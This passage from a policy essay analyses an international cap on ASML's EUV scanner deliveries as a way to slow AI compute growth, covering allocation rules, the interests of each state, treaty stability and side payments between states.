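Firms that design chips but don't make them, such as Nvidia and Apple, would lose under any rule, because every rule makes wafers scarcer and none gives these firms allowances. Big cloud companies have some protection because, according to CSIS, they have signed long-term agreements with memory makers that guarantee them priority at high but stable prices. Smaller AI companies and most makers of phones and cars would have to compete for what was left. Nvidia might recover part of its loss by charging more for its processors, so its customers would probably bear much of the cost.

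### Why incumbents' support may be bad for buyers

In the example, buyers spend nearly the same amount on chips as they would without the cap but get 8% fewer chips. This loss would grow each year. If ASML could otherwise deliver 85 scanners a year, a cap of 48 would leave the world with 23% fewer scanners after five years. The cap would also make every existing scanner more valuable.

A large chipmaker could support a cap for reasons unrelated to AI safety. It would benefit from a low cap, free allowances and a small reserve for newcomers, and would want the cap to continue after governments no longer thought it necessary. Officials would have trouble ignoring its advice because its engineers would supply much of the evidence about whether more scanners were safe or useful.

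Governments may still need chipmakers' support to agree on a cap. They could find out how much the rent matters to a chipmaker by asking whether it would support the same cap with auctioned allowances and a fixed end date. A firm that would back the cap only if allowances were free and permanent would mainly be asking for protection from competition.

### The states

Governments care about jobs, tax revenue and security as well as their chipmakers' profits. The table shows what each government has said or done and, separately, which allocation rule would probably leave it better off than no cap.

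| State | Known position or action | Rule that would probably make it better off |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Restricts exports to China but prefers multilateral controls | An auction that gives it most of the revenue |
| Taiwan | Requires approval for TSMC's investments abroad | Host-state quotas based on installed scanners |
| South Korea | Hosts the fabs that took the most EUV scanners in early 2026 | Honoured orders, then shares based on recent deliveries, if memory prices rise enough |
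| United States | Pursues dominance in AI and keeps EUV scanners out of China | None on economic grounds |
| Japan | Subsidises Rapidus and fabs owned by TSMC and Micron | A generous reserve, with allowances that firms can move between countries |
| Germany and the EU | Want more chipmaking and more data centres | An auction that shares the revenue with them |
| China | Wants to make its own chips and chipmaking equipment | Almost any rule, if China stays outside the agreement |

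The earlier formula can also estimate revenue from the fabs in each state. Under host-state quotas, Taiwan would get every scanner it wanted, and its fab revenue would be 8% higher than without a cap. Fab revenue would fall by about 2% in South Korea and about 15% in the United States. If firms held the allowances instead, the American loss would be about 4%. Taiwan would also become harder to replace as a source of advanced chips, which its government might see as good for its security.

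Japan hosts fabs and also sells chipmaking equipment, and fewer scanners would mean fewer orders for Tokyo Electron's etching and coating machines. The reserve would have to help Rapidus a great deal to make up for that. Germany has no fab that needs EUV, so it would share in Zeiss's losses without receiving any rent. The EU as a whole would also pay more for chips, and CSIS describes European Commission plans to triple data centre capacity within seven years.

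The Netherlands could lose up to €0.8 billion a year in tax, assuming ASML would have paid its expected rate of about 17% on the lost profit, all of it to the Dutch government. A sixth of the auction revenue in the example would replace that tax. Compensating ASML as well would take nearly all of the revenue. If ASML raised its price instead, there would be no auction revenue to share.

The dispute over the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2026, is the best guide to how the Dutch government might defend ASML. The bill would ban the sale and servicing of important chipmaking machines for China, including many DUV scanners. The US government would first try to persuade its allies to adopt the controls, and would impose them itself if the allies had not agreed by a deadline. According to CSIS, the Netherlands has often restricted exports discreetly, partly because of American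 pressure, while trying to limit Chinese retaliation. It prefers multilateral talks to hurting its leading company on another government's orders.

The Dutch have recently faced such retaliation. In 2025 the government took control of Nexperia, a maker of simple chips, partly because of American pressure. China retaliated, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda factories as far away as Mexico.

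China provided 27% of ASML's revenue in 2025. A cap on EUV scanners would not affect those sales, since none of them are EUV, but it would limit EUV sales to everyone else. ASML increasingly depends on those other buyers, as China's share of its machine sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*. The Dutch government would therefore probably resist an EUV cap demanded by the United States at least as strongly as the MATCH Act. It might be more open to a treaty that China had also signed, because China would then have less reason to retaliate.

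China would gain from a cap even if it received no scanners, because the cap would slow its competitors' growth. The gain would be small at first. The American Enterprise Institute puts China's output of advanced chips at 1% to 2% of the American-led supply chain's, and an 8% cut in its competitors' capacity would raise a 2% ratio to only about 2.2%. China would pay more for imported chips, but its memory makers would earn more.

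For the same reason, an EUV cap alone looks like a poor bargain to Washington, because it would restrict American and allied chipmakers but not Chinese ones. American officials would probably demand tighter limits on China's DUV scanners in return. The American Enterprise Institute already wants the United States and its allies to refuse exports of advanced lithography machines to China by default, and to stop servicing the most capable ones there. It notes that the machines need specialised maintenance about every six months. Such terms would make consent much more costly for the Netherlands, because ASML's sales to China were worth about €8.8 billion in 2025, slightly more than the estimated loss from the EUV cap itself.

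### Who can block a cap and who can leave

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied treaties that no outside authority can enforce. Such an agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In Barrett's model, an agreement can attract many members only when cooperation achieves little more than countries would achieve alone. When it would achieve much more, only a few join, because each country prefers to enjoy the benefits while others bear the costs.

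Slower growth in AI computing has the same problem. If it makes the world safer, it does so for every state, including those that refuse to join. A state will stay in the agreement if

its loss from a weaker cap + payments it would forfeit + penalties > its profit from leaving

Most states could not profit from leaving a scanner cap, which gives it a large advantage over a pollution treaty. If South Korea withdrew, its chipmakers would still need scanners from ASML, and the Dutch government could still refuse to license the exports. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes a similar point about AI chips. Each of the goods covered by the main group of nuclear exporters has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

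The agreement therefore depends mainly on the Netherlands and the United States. The Dutch government could end it by licensing more scanners, but the United States could respond by withholding the light sources ASML needs. If the United States left first, American fabs would still need Dutch licences for extra scanners. Because each government can check the other, the more serious danger is that they would weaken the cap together. The United States has repeatedly pressed the Dutch to restrict exports, and a later administration could press them to let more scanners go to Arizona.

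The temptation to trade outside the cap would grow as the cap tightened. At a gross margin of 56%, a scanner that sells for €230 million costs ASML about €100 million to make. If the marginal buyer would pay €330 million, ASML and that buyer would gain €230 million between them from each scanner delivered outside the cap. A modest cap would be easier to sustain but would achieve less, which is close to Barrett's general result.

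In the longer term, buyers could also look for another supplier. China is already trying, and in December 2025 it began requiring its fabs to get at least half of their equipment from domestic makers. Its own lithography machines meet only about 1% of its needs, according to CSIS, and they are not EUV scanners. A cap would give Samsung or the Japanese government a new reason to finance a competitor to ASML, though developing an EUV scanner would probably take many years.

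### Paying states to join

Side payments can help when a cap benefits the members as a group but leaves some of them worse off. The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol, whose members agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund. Through it, industrialised countries pay developing countries' extra costs of giving up ozone-damaging chemicals. The fund had $160 million for its first three years, with up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

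Several features of the fund and its treaty would suit a scanner cap. The fund paid for specific projects, so a government could not take the money and keep its old factories. Donors and recipients had equal numbers of seats on the committee that ran it, and decisions needed a majority in each group. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside, which gave them a reason to join.

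But the fund mostly paid for a one-time switch to other chemicals and equipment, while ASML and the states that lost fabs would want payment every year. The sums would also be far larger. In the example, an auction would raise €4.8 billion a year, and compensating ASML in full would use all of it, leaving nothing for South Korea, Japan or China.

Governments could offer concessions other than money. The United States has imposed steep tariffs on European goods, and lowering them might win European support at little cost to the American budget. South Korea might accept fewer scanners if ASML honoured existing orders from Korean chipmakers. Spreading any compensation over several years would help keep the agreement together, because a state that left would lose whatever it had not yet received. ASML should also lose its compensation if it delivered scanners outside the cap.

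Payments can redistribute the cost of a cap but not eliminate it. Someone still has to value slower AI growth enough to bear that cost, and it is unclear whether any of the governments involved currently does.

### Washington and Beijing

The most serious political objection is that no division of scanners could satisfy both Washington and Beijing. The United States would not accept China getting even one scanner a year, and China might reject a cap that gave it none.

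A cap could begin without China, which receives no EUV scanners anyway. This would work for a few years, and China would benefit. But Congress would probably not accept it for long, because Washington would be restraining its own side while China kept expanding with DUV machines.

Another reply is to offer China something other than scanners. Belfield suggests making access to advanced AI chips the main reward for joining a set of international AI agreements, with imports reserved for states whose AI regulation meets a common standard. The supply of monitored chips discussed earlier would fit this plan. In theory, it could satisfy both sides, because the United States would keep the scanners out of China and China would get more computing power than it has now.

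American analysts disagree about whether export controls make such a deal more likely. Supporters see the controls as leverage, because China would have less reason to accept a treaty if it could catch up without one. They think Washington should relax the controls only as part of an agreement. Critics answer that the United States already has plenty of leverage and that trust is scarcer. They point out that Washington did not introduce the controls to obtain a joint limit on AI, so China has little reason to expect one in exchange. CSIS adds that cutting exports reduces Washington's later influence over China.

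Both arguments have some merit, and they are compatible. The United States could keep its EUV ban while negotiating, and state in advance what limits on Chinese chipmaking it would accept in return for more chips, so that China at least knows the terms.

The objection is right about scanners, since no number of machines installed in China seems acceptable to both governments today. It is weaker against a deal that combines chips, limits on DUV machines and payments to ASML. The larger obstacle is that neither government has shown that it wants AI computing to grow more slowly. If both wanted that, they could probably agree on a division, and China might agree to receive no scanners in exchange for enough chips.
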